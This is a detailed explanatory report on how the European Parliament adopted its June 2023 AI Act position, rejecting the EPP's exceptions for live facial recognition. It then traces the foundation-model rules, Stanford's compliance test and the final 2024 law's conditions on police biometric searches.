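# The European Parliament's June 2023 position on the AI Act and the defeat of the EPP's biometric amendments

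## How the deal on facial recognition was made, broken and upheld, April 2021 to 14 June 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Just before that vote, it rejected amendments from its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), that would have let police use live facial recognition in public in exceptional cases.

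The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023), a Euronews report, describes a pyramid of minimal, limited, high and unacceptable risk. Minimal-risk systems face few obligations or none, and limited-risk systems mainly have to disclose that they are AI. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but must meet requirements, including those on data, documentation and human oversight. Article 5 of the Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, which are called prohibited practices.

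Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate and vote, then each work out their own amendments, and both must approve the same final text. Members called rapporteurs steer a law through Parliament. The rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian in the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal group Renew Europe. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a mandate, an amended version of the whole proposal for its negotiators to take into the trilogues, the closed-door talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. A mandate is an opening position and has no legal force.

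Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The 2023 dispute was almost entirely about the difference between two forms of it. Real-time identification matches people while they are being filmed, so officers can stop someone on the spot. Post identification searches recorded footage later.

### Three exceptions to a ban

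The Commission's 2021 proposal put police use of real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces on the list of prohibited practices, then allowed it where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- the targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
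- the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of someone suspected or guilty of an offence listed in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use beforehand, though in urgent cases the police could start before requesting approval. Each member state could decide whether to permit these uses at all. The Commission classified post identification as high-risk rather than prohibiting it.

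Readers disagreed about whether this proposal was a ban with exceptions or a permission with conditions. The *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) from Eurosmart, the digital security industry's trade association, called the proposal balanced and urged MEPs to vote down amendments that would make the ban complete. Aszódi, a policy manager at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, saw a whole array of exceptions in the same text.

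The Council sided with the Commission. Its December 2022 position stopped short of an outright ban, as Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* noted. The Council kept all three purposes but loosened two. A threat no longer had to be imminent, and could be a threat to critical infrastructure. The Council also covered offences beyond the arrest-warrant ones if they carried at least five years in prison under national law. Anyone in Parliament who wanted a complete ban would therefore be negotiating against both the Council and the Commission.

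There were early signs that Parliament might want one. In October 2021 MEPs debated a non-binding report by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, on the use of AI by police and courts. They rejected changes proposed by some EPP members, according to Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU institutions.

### The deal of 27 April and the committee votes of 11 May

The internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees shared responsibility for the AI Act. After months of talks, the political groups reached an agreement on 27 April 2023. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported a late exchange over the prohibited practices. A ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of people's private communications had been proposed two weeks earlier, but the other groups dropped it after the EPP objected. In return, the EPP had to accept a wider ban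 on biometric identification, covering use on recorded material ("post" use) as well as real-time use.

The wider ban had an exception that let police search recorded footage in cases of serious crime if a judge approved beforehand. This was a concession to the EPP if compared with a full ban on real-time and post identification, but the April text was still stricter than the Commission's proposal, which did not prohibit post identification. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* later presented the exception as a concession obtained by the group of Manfred Weber, the EPP's leader. The article wrongly places the compromise after the committee vote in May. Mangin's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* had already reported the exception as part of the April deal.

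The deal also covered procedure, and this was the part that broke down. A Parliament official told Euractiv that every group would have to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments". The EPP, which has a strong law-and-order wing, was the "only partial exception". It agreed not to table "key" votes, meaning votes whose outcome might endanger its support for the whole file, but Euractiv wrote that it might still try to change the ban on post identification.

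When the committees voted on 11 May, they held a separate vote on the ban on biometric identification. The rapporteurs had expected it to be close, but it was not. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* gives 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party who sat with the Greens, gave slightly different figures, 57:36:10, in Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*. If Breyer was following the usual order of for, against and abstaining, 36 members voted against the ban rather than abstaining. That would fit a group that openly opposed the ban and had 29 members voting that day. On either count, the ban had a majority of the votes cast.

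The committees then adopted the whole report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe and Parliament's press release. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 names in favour. It also records that 26 of the EPP's 29 members voted for the report, which included the ban. They included Jeroen Lenaers, Geoffroy Didier, Javier Zarzalejos, Karlo Ressler and Krzysztof Hetman, who all argued for exceptions to the ban a month later. Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, both Swedish, voted against, and Andreas Schwab of Germany abstained.

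### The amendments of June

Groups had until 7 June to table amendments for the plenary vote, according to Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote*. The EPP's amendments returned to the Commission's approach. According to Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, they would have let police use real-time identification in three situations: to look for a missing person, to prevent a terrorist attack, or to find someone wanted under a European arrest warrant.

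Didier described the third case differently in the debate, as the arrest of people who had committed offences punishable by at least three years in prison. Both descriptions resemble the Commission's 2021 formula, which combined the list of offences in the arrest-warrant law with a three-year threshold. This exception was by far the broadest, because many people are wanted for such offences at any moment, whereas a missing child or an expected attack is a specific event that ends. EPP speakers talked about it least, and Schwab told the chamber that the group sought only two exceptions, for missing children and for terrorism.

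The other groups objected to the content of the amendments, but the accusation that the EPP had broken its word drew more attention. Biometric Update's *Everyone has an opinion about AI policies and regulations*, summarising Euractiv's reporting, quotes an unnamed Parliament official: "The agreement was no group amendments." Parliament's rules also allow a twentieth of the members to table plenary amendments together, so dissenters in the EPP could have tabled their own without the group's name on them. The official feared that other groups would now follow with changes of their own, and that "anything is possible". An EPP representative dismissed the charge as fake news, saying that the flexibility granted to the group on remote biometrics gave it the right to table the amendments. The European Conservative reported that the other groups denied any such permission existed.

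Who was right depends on what an unpublished understanding covered. The best contemporary evidence, Euractiv's April report, favours the EPP's critics. It confirms that the EPP had some room for manoeuvre, so a flat denial goes too far. But that room concerned post identification, the part of the ban that the EPP had accepted late and reluctantly, whereas the June amendments reopened real-time identification. The EPP had one decent reply. Schwab said in the chamber that the group had also asked for a separate vote on the point in committee, and that nobody could claim to be surprised by its views.

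Breyer tabled a counter-amendment to ban AI systems for analysing people's behaviour. The European Conservative expected the EPP's text to clash with The Left's proposal for a total ban on biometric identification by the authorities.

### The debate of 13 June

MEPs debated the issue in Strasbourg the day before the vote. The European Parliament's verbatim record, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), shows about a dozen EPP members asking for exceptions.

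Lenaers, a Dutch member, argued that every second counts when a child goes missing, and said that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. An open letter to MEPs from AMBER Alert Europe, a foundation concerned with missing children, gives the same figure and attributes it to European data and research by the FBI. The figure covers only children who were abducted and then found dead, a very small part of the more than 250,000 whom the foundation counts as reported missing in the EU each year. It shows that speed matters in the worst cases, but not that facial recognition would find such a child in time.

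The foundation's letter made a stronger argument, which the EPP might have used more. The committee text let police use biometric identification on recorded footage to investigate crimes such as money laundering and corruption, but not to find a missing child. The foundation argued, in effect, that if the technology was acceptable for tracing a money launderer, it should be acceptable for saving a life.

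Didier, from France, said groups on the left were putting ideology above safety and would have to explain themselves to the public. Kokalari wanted the law to protect citizens, not terrorists. Schwab mentioned countries where terrorism had affected national identity. Zarzalejos, from Spain, complained that opponents brought up China whenever anyone raised a legitimate security concern, when the question was whether to allow specific exceptions in European states under the rule of law. Others focused on safeguards, including Tom Vandenkendelaere of Belgium, whose written statement called for prior approval from a judge and limits on time and place.

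Benifei answered that such cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but had proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, above all for women, children and people who are not white. Tudorache objected that mass surveillance was what China did, "not us". Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens' group, asked colleagues to imagine the worst politician in their own country holding the remote control.

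Vitanov described an American military test in which eight soldiers all evaded an AI system built to detect people. Some somersaulted for 300 metres, some hid under cardboard boxes and one dressed as a tree. Vitanov concluded that those who want to hide will always find a way and that the innocent will suffer. The story supports the first claim but not the second. The system had to detect people, which is a different task from matching a face to a database, and failing to detect someone harms no innocent person. For the second claim, Vitanov relied on findings of racial bias from non-governmental organisations and from a parliamentary visit to Washington.

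Breyer came closest to identifying the difficulty with narrow exceptions. Courts are looking for thousands of people at any given time, so a rule that allows live searches for wanted persons could justify keeping the cameras on permanently. A live system also has to scan everyone who walks past to find one face. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), similarly worried that the searches would start with terrorists and missing children, then extend to serious crime, and then to other suspects. The EPP's answer was to require judicial approval and limit searches by time and place. These safeguards would help as long as judges refused broad requests, but they would help much less with the exception for wanted criminals, because there would nearly always be some reason to search.

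Neither side had much evidence on whether live recognition works. Breyer said that it had never led to the discovery of a single terrorist and that up to 99 per cent of the suspicions it raised were false. He gave no source for either claim. No speaker for the exceptions named a child that live recognition had found or an attack it had prevented.

Benifei closed by citing the compromise the EPP had already accepted. "When the worst happens, we can act", he said, because after a crime police could still use facial recognition on recorded footage, under a judge's control. He described the text fairly, but it did not cover the EPP's two favourite cases, preventing an attack and finding a missing child, because the attack would not yet have happened and a child can be missing without any sign of a crime.

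### The votes of 14 June

Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report two votes on biometrics from the following day. MEPs kept the ban on real-time identification, without the exceptions, by 335 votes to 235. They also rejected an EPP recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law, by 327 to 233. It would have stated that in extraordinary circumstances the benefits to society, particularly to children's safety, could outweigh the technology's risks.

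HowTheyVote.eu, a site that tracks voting in Parliament, lists that day's votes in *Amendments* (2023), which helps to match these counts to texts. The list contains only one vote on Article 5(1)(d), the Commission's clause on real-time identification. That vote was on amendments 220 to 223, which came from the committees and which Eurosmart's *AI act* includes among the changes that would turn the Commission's limited ban into a complete one. A count of 335 *in favour* of the ban fits that vote. It was in effect also a vote against the EPP's exceptions, which would explain why the press reported it as the defeat of an amendment. The count of 233 to 327 almost certainly belongs to amendment 800, the only new paragraph on the list that would have followed recital 18, where the proposal discusses real-time identification.

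The EPP held just under 180 of Parliament's 705 seats, so at least 55 of the 235 votes against the ban came from other groups. The four groups that had supported the ban, S&D, Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left, held about 350 seats, enough to supply all 335 votes in favour if their members had attended and voted with their groups. Some probably voted differently, and the debate had shown divisions on both sides. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian member of Renew Europe, opposed a complete ban and wanted to allow real-time use with a court's permission for especially serious crimes. Alessandro Panza, of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, urged colleagues not to be afraid of using AI against terrorism. Rooken, by contrast, wanted neither real-time nor post identification, and the Finnish EPP member Sirpa Pietikäinen called for caution on facial recognition.

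All the EPP's amendments on biometric identification failed, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The plenary left the committees' version unchanged, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. "It's better to respect pacts", Benifei said of the EPP. "Otherwise, you lose face."

Benifei also said that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the report in the final vote. The group had good reasons to, because biometrics was one dispute in a very long text and the EPP liked much of the rest. Deirdre Clune, who spoke for the group in the debate, did not mention facial recognition. She praised a definition of AI that matched the OECD's and the "sandboxes" in which companies could test new systems under supervision. Schwab welcomed rules that would be the same in all 27 countries and would spare makers of medical devices from double regulation. Vandenkendelaere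 approved of giving systems like ChatGPT extra transparency duties instead of an automatic high-risk label. The April deal had also kept out the ban on monitoring private communications.

Losing on facial recognition also did the EPP little harm. Schwab had described the amendments as an attempt to push the starting point for talks with the Council in a particular direction. The EPP failed to move Parliament's starting point, but the Council's already contained the exceptions the group wanted, and the final law would have to satisfy the Council too. Voting down the whole mandate over one clause would have delayed a law the group supported, when it could still hope to get the exceptions through negotiations. After the vote, Tudorache formally asked Parliament to send the file into negotiations and told the chamber "we start tonight", according to the European Parliament's record, *Ley de Inteligencia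 Artificial* (2023).

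## What the mandate would have banned and what it asked of foundation models

Parliament's negotiators took 771 amendments into the trilogues. Many are minor, such as the replacement of "user" with "deployer" for a person or body that uses an AI system professionally. The two largest changes were a longer list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and a new Article 28b on foundation models, the large, adaptable models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal predated ChatGPT and had no specific rules for foundation models.

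### The prohibited practices

The Commission had proposed banning subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time biometric identification by the police. Parliament widened all four bans and added five more.

Parliament removed the police exceptions from the Commission's ban on real-time identification and extended the ban beyond law enforcement. It would also have applied to shops, stadium owners and public authorities other than the police, in any physical place open to the public. The ban still covered only the use of such systems. A recital called for a ban on exporting AI systems meant for prohibited practices, but it was unclear whether a European company could still make real-time systems and sell them abroad.

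The definition of "real-time" included identification after "limited delays" but set no maximum length for a delay. The missing limit mattered more under the mandate than under the Commission's text. Under the mandate, a police search of ten-minute-old footage would have been illegal if it counted as real-time, but could have been legal with a judge's approval if it counted as post identification.

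The ban on post identification, which the Commission had only classed as high-risk, applied to footage of publicly accessible spaces and kept the exception agreed in April. Police could make only targeted searches, for a specific crime that had already taken place and was listed in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The list includes terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking, money laundering, corruption and organised crime, but not murder, so police investigating an ordinary murder could not have relied on the exception. The clause was also carelessly drafted, because the "pre-judicial authorisation" it required could mean approval before a case reaches a judge. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the vote, gives the evident meaning that a court had to approve the search first.

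Biometric categorisation means sorting people into groups by their faces, voices or other bodily features, whether or not the system identifies them. The Commission's proposal mainly required users to tell people when such a system was operating. Parliament's position would have banned systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics, except for approved therapeutic uses with consent. A recital lists race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and political orientation, among others, and adds every ground of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age. Read literally, the ban could have covered a supermarket camera that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol, as well as software that purportedly detects whether someone is gay.

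The Commission had also put predictive policing in the high-risk category. Parliament voted to ban AI systems that assess a person's or group's risk of offending, or predict an offence, including an administrative one, on the basis of profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour. The ban's recital discusses only law enforcement, but the article has no such limit, which left some doubt about whether it covered private companies that screen customers for likely fraud. Police could still profile people while detecting or investigating crimes, and could search large data sets for unknown patterns, but both uses would be classed as high-risk. A force that wanted to keep a predictive system could have argued that the system was only detecting crime.

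Parliament added a ban on AI systems that "create or expand" facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, the mass collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The Commission's proposal had no equivalent. Clearview AI, an American company, had built its business on such a database. Parliament's text did not define "untargeted". It also did not expressly forbid searching an existing database, although data protection law might.

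The Commission had proposed classing emotion recognition as high-risk when police or border authorities used it, and requiring that people be informed in other settings. Parliament instead banned AI systems that infer emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and educational institutions. It argued in a recital that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that no facial expression or pulse rate reliably corresponds to one emotion. That objection applies equally to shops that analyse their customers' faces, a use Parliament left legal but high-risk. Where other laws allowed lie detectors for police and border guards, Parliament also left them on the high-risk list, although a polygraph relies on much the same kind of inference. The workplace ban, by contrast, was very broad. It did not mention bodily data, so it might have covered software that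 judges employees' moods from their emails, and it had no exception for safety or medical uses.

Parliament's changes to the three remaining bans were smaller. The ban on manipulation would have covered deliberately deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and any "significant" harm, not only physical or psychological harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would have extended to those based on people's personality traits or social or economic situation. The ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result) would have applied to private companies too.

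### The rules for foundation models

Parliament added three definitions to Article 3. A foundation model is an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A general-purpose AI system can be used for many applications it was not specifically designed for. GPT-4 is a foundation model, and a chatbot built on it is a general-purpose AI system. The third term, "large training runs", means producing powerful models that need computing resources above "a very high threshold". MEPs gave no figure for the threshold, and no duty in Article 28b depended on it. OpenAI and a small research group would have had the same obligations if their models met the definition of a foundation model.

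Before putting a foundation model on the market, its provider would have had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets with appropriate governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and the data biased;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them extensively, with independent experts involved in evaluating the model;
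- follow standards for reducing energy use and waste once these existed, and design the model so that people could measure its energy consumption;
- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream developers, the companies that build products on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance;
- register the model in an EU database.

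Registration was the most concrete of these duties. In its entry, a provider had to describe the model's data sources, computing power, training time, benchmark performance and test results. It also had to list the risks it had not mitigated and explain why it could not. OpenAI had just refused to publish much of this for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

The other duties left far more to the provider. Article 28b required "appropriate" levels of safety and interpretability but defined them only by reference to the state of the art and to future standards and benchmarks. It did not require an outside body to approve a model before release. Independent experts had to take part in evaluation, but the article gave them no power to block a model.

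Providers of models used for generative AI, systems that produce text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. The first was to comply with Article 52(1), which requires telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Parliament's summary describes this duty more broadly, as disclosing that content was AI-generated and helping to distinguish deepfakes from real images. The second was to train their models with adequate safeguards against content that breaches EU law, without harming freedom of expression. This was narrower than a general ban on illegal content, because much of the law on speech, including most defamation law, is national.

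Finally, they had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data protected by copyright. Parliament did not define "sufficiently detailed". Because copyright arises without registration, a company that had trained a model on much of the public internet would have struggled to separate protected material from the rest, and listing individual works would have been almost impossible. If the company had listed only its main datasets, an author would have learned very little about whether it had used a particular book.

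Parliament exempted most free and open-source AI components from the Act but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption, so Article 28b applied to them whatever their licence. Its duties began when a provider placed a model on the market or put it into service, and a recital stated that uploading open-source components to an open repository should not count as either. A developer who only posted a model online could therefore have argued that the duties did not apply, although the recital probably could not have overridden two explicit articles.

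Parliament proposed fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for breaches of Article 28b, which covered foundation models. For prohibited practices, it raised the Commission's maximum from €30 million or 6 per cent to €40 million or 7 per cent. For most other breaches, it halved the Commission's maximum from €20 million or 4 per cent to the same limit as for foundation models.

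### Stanford's test of ten providers

The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how far companies already met the new rules. They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text and selected the 12 that they could assess from public information. The 12 covered data (three), computing resources (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three).

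The researchers wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each of the 12 requirements, so the highest possible total was 48. The two lead authors each scored ten providers and their main models independently, then settled the final scores with the rest of the team. Their independent scores agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. This statistic corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete.

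No provider came close to full marks. BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest with 36 points. Tech Brew (2023) reported 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) listed the lowest scores as 7 for Anthropic and 5 for the German company Aleph Alpha.

Providers scored worst on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. Many listed the risks of their models, but few described what they had done to reduce them or whether it worked, and none explained why some risks could not be mitigated. Open models did well on disclosing data and computing resources, with the non-profit EleutherAI scoring 19 out of 20. Closed models such as PaLM 2, which scored 11 out of 12, did better on deployment because a company that controls access to its model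 can monitor and restrict how people use it.

These scores measured public disclosure more than compliance. A company might have tested its model thoroughly and published nothing, and some of the documents that Article 28b required were for authorities and downstream developers, not the public. The researchers also based their scales on their own interpretation of vague wording. In one respect the test was too generous, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged, because the ten requirements they left out included some of the most demanding. Article 28b was not yet law, so no company was breaking the law by falling short of it.

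Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. The better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement added up to 42 out of 48, so between them the two providers were already doing most of what Parliament wanted. This is weaker evidence that a single company could do everything, because the combined score drew on the strengths of both an open release and a closed one, and the study found that providers with one set of strengths tended to lack the other. The case that providers could disclose more was stronger, since nothing technical prevented a closed provider from publishing its energy use or data sources, although it might have had commercial reasons to keep them secret. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) states that the centre worked extensively with EU legislators in the months after the test.

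### Other additions, and the objections

Parliament also added duties for deployers and rights for the people affected. Before first using most high-risk systems, a deployer would have had to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including the risks to marginalised groups, and plan how to mitigate any harm. Without a detailed plan, it could not have used the system. People could complain to a national authority, and anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system could ask the deployer to explain the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the data behind it. Parliament also added to the high-risk list the recommender systems that the largest social media platforms use to choose what users see, and systems meant to influence how people vote, though not tools that only help to organise a campaign.

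Rights groups, including the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), welcomed the bans on biometric surveillance but objected that Parliament had not done enough for migrants. Authorities could still use AI to assess the risk posed by a person entering the EU, to examine evidence in asylum applications and to forecast migration. Parliament regulated these uses without banning them. It put border surveillance and migration forecasting on the high-risk list and banned emotion recognition at borders. It also gave the EU's existing large-scale IT systems, including its migration databases, four years to comply, whereas the Commission had largely exempted them. These changes improved on the Commission's proposal but did not answer the complaint about unequal treatment, because Parliament still allowed authorities to assess a migrant as a security risk or a likely irregular immigrant while it considered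 profiling a resident as a likely offender unacceptable.

The same groups objected to a change in how systems were classified as high-risk. Under the Commission's text, every system in the listed categories was automatically high-risk. Parliament added the condition that the system had to pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and let the provider judge first whether it did. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants could decide that its own product did not pose such a risk and was therefore exempt from the high-risk requirements.

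The mandate included safeguards against this. The provider had to send its reasons to the national authority, which had three months to object, and the Commission had to publish guidelines beforehand on what counted as a significant risk. Providers who misclassified a system risked a fine only if they put it on the market before the deadline for objections. A provider who waited three months and heard nothing would have escaped that fine, even if the authority had lacked the staff to read the notification, though the authority could still investigate later under its general powers. The critics were right that the burden had shifted, because an official would now have to notice a bad classification and challenge it.

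Axel Voss, a German EPP member who had drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion on the Act, made the opposite criticism, that it overlapped with existing EU laws and placed too great a burden on companies. Parliament had tried to limit the overlap. Manufacturers already subject to EU product safety law could have their AI checked in the same procedure, companies could adapt their existing quality management systems, and deployers could combine the rights assessment with the one that data protection law required. But the mandate also instructed the Commission to look for gaps and overlaps with sector-specific laws, which suggests that MEPs knew they had not found them all.

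Voss had a reasonable case about the burden. Small companies still had to carry out a rights assessment, though they did not have to consult affected groups, and Article 28b made no allowance for a provider's size. Bommasani and colleagues wanted providers to disclose more, including how people used their models, but even they suggested imposing such extra duties only on the most influential companies, as the EU already did with very large online platforms.

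## Live facial recognition from the trilogues to police use, June 2023 to December 2026

Negotiators held the first trilogue on the evening of 14 June 2023, hours after the plenary vote, mainly to open the talks formally. They met again on 18 July, in early October and on 24 October. Those rounds dealt mostly with high-risk systems and, later, foundation models. The main questions about police use were still open when the fifth and last trilogue began on 6 December. It ran for about 22 hours, broke off on 7 December and resumed the next morning. The negotiators announced a deal late on 8 December.

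### What Parliament gave up and what it got

The member states' governments wanted to restore the exceptions for real-time identification and exempt national security from the Act. They also objected to most of Parliament's other bans on police tools. Refusing was risky for Benifei and Tudorache, because a breakdown in the talks could have delayed the law until after the European elections of June 2024. A threat to reject the whole Act over facial recognition would not have been very credible either, since Parliament's largest group had asked for similar exceptions six months earlier.

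Parliament's negotiators therefore gave up the complete ban and obtained tighter conditions on the exceptions. The list of offences that justify a live search for a suspect shrank from the Commission's 32 categories to 16, and the sentence threshold rose from three years to four. The negotiators also secured bans on untargeted scraping of facial images and on emotion recognition at work and in education.

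The governments won an exclusion for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service that searches live cameras for a terrorist suspect can therefore be outside Article 5, while a police force looking for the same person has to meet all the article's conditions.

### How a live search becomes legal

Article 5 still bans police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they meet these conditions:

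1. The member state must have a law permitting such searches. It can permit all the purposes in the Act, some of them or none, and can set stricter conditions. Without a national law, the ban is complete.
2. The search must be strictly necessary to find a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety; or to locate or identify someone suspected or convicted of an offence in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
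3. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an urgent case they can register it afterwards.
4. A court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police can start first, but must request approval within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
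5. The search must have limits on time, place and the people sought. The police cannot take a decision that harms someone's legal position on the strength of a match alone, and must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

Annex II includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, environmental crime and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons. It omits fraud, corruption and money laundering, all of which are in the arrest-warrant law.

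| Live searches for | Commission, 2021 | EPP, June 2023 | Mandate, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing people and victims | Victims of crime, missing children | Missing people | Banned | Missing people, victims of three kinds of crime |
| Threats | Terrorism, imminent danger to life | Terrorism | Banned | Terrorism, imminent danger to life |
| Wanted people | Arrest-warrant offences, three-year threshold | People wanted under a European arrest warrant | Banned | 16 offences, four-year threshold |

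Suppose the police want to use a station's live cameras to find a man wanted for armed robbery, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Commission's text would have allowed this with a court's approval, and so would the EPP's if there was a European arrest warrant for him. Parliament's mandate would have banned it, and would have let the police search the station's recordings afterwards only if the robbery counted as organised crime. The final law allows the live search if national law does. If the man is wanted for fraud instead, the Commission's and the EPP's texts would still have allowed the live search, but the final law prohibits it.

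The final text also partly addresses Breyer's objection that courts are always looking for thousands of people. Police may search only for specifically targeted individuals, which should stop them from loading every open warrant into the system. But Article 5 does not prevent them from obtaining successive approvals to search for different people at the same station.

### The other bans and recorded footage

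Parliament's ban on untargeted scraping survived intact, and its ban on social scoring still covers private companies. Most of its other additions became narrower, as the European Parliament's summary of the final text shows:

- The ban on predicting crime applies only when a prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Forecasts of where crime will happen are legal.
- The ban on biometric categorisation covers inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not mention age or gender, so supermarket cameras can still estimate customers' ages.
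- The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety uses. Police and border authorities can use it as a high-risk system.

The ban on real-time identification applies only to law enforcement, as in the Commission's proposal. Shops and stadium owners have to follow data protection law instead.

Parliament lost most of its limit on post identification, which returned to the high-risk category. Under Article 26(10), police need approval from a court or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours, and each search must relate to a specific offence, which no longer has to be serious. Police need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect on the basis of objective facts linked to the offence. This exception is large, because an obvious reason to search footage is to put a name to a face. But the final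 text fixes two defects of Parliament's mandate by letting police search recordings for a missing person or in an ordinary murder case.

### The vote of March 2024 and the first national laws

On 13 March 2024 Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's roll-call data, 153 of the 158 EPP members who voted were in favour and one was against. The Greens, who had supported the complete ban, voted 58 to 6 in favour, but 21 of 29 members of The Left voted against. Most of the ban's supporters evidently preferred passing the Act without the ban to rejecting it.

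The Act's prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines that helped clarify how much delay separates post identification from real-time, which the mandate had left open. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where the camera filmed them. The Act's penalty rules applied from August 2025, although each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The rules on police use of remote biometric identification do not bind Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU justice policy.

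Hungary soon tested the boundary between real-time and post identification. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that breach its law against depicting homosexuality to minors, in effect Pride marches, and allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition. Taking part was a minor offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Annex II lists no such offence, so a live search for marchers would have been illegal. However, Hungarian police send still images to a state institute for comparison, which the government could present as post identification. Rights groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that the comparison could be quick enough to count as real-time. The Commission's guidelines would have supported them if police had matched faces during a march. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched in Budapest that June despite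 the ban, and the police said afterwards that they would not pursue participants.

The German state of Hesse kept closer to the two uses the EPP had emphasised most. In July 2025 its police began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station, with a court order, to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, and to prevent terrorist attacks.

Better evidence on accuracy is available now than MEPs had in 2023, though much of it comes from police forces assessing their own systems. In a test with volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the German federal police reported that the systems recognised more than 80 per cent of the people sought and gave false alarms for fewer than 0.1 per cent of passers-by. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that rate could still mean up to 100 false alarms daily. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency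 (FRA) likewise warned in a 2019 paper on facial recognition that even small error rates can wrongly flag hundreds of people in busy places.

London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU and the Act, has reported much lower error rates. In the year to September 2025 it scanned about three million faces, received about 2,000 alerts and made 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, which is a worrying pattern, though the sample is very small. These figures contradict Breyer's claim that up to 99 per cent of suspicions are false, at least for a recent system whose alerts officers check. However, they mainly support using the technology to search for wanted people, and provide little evidence about its use for missing children or terrorist attacks.

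### Italy's decree

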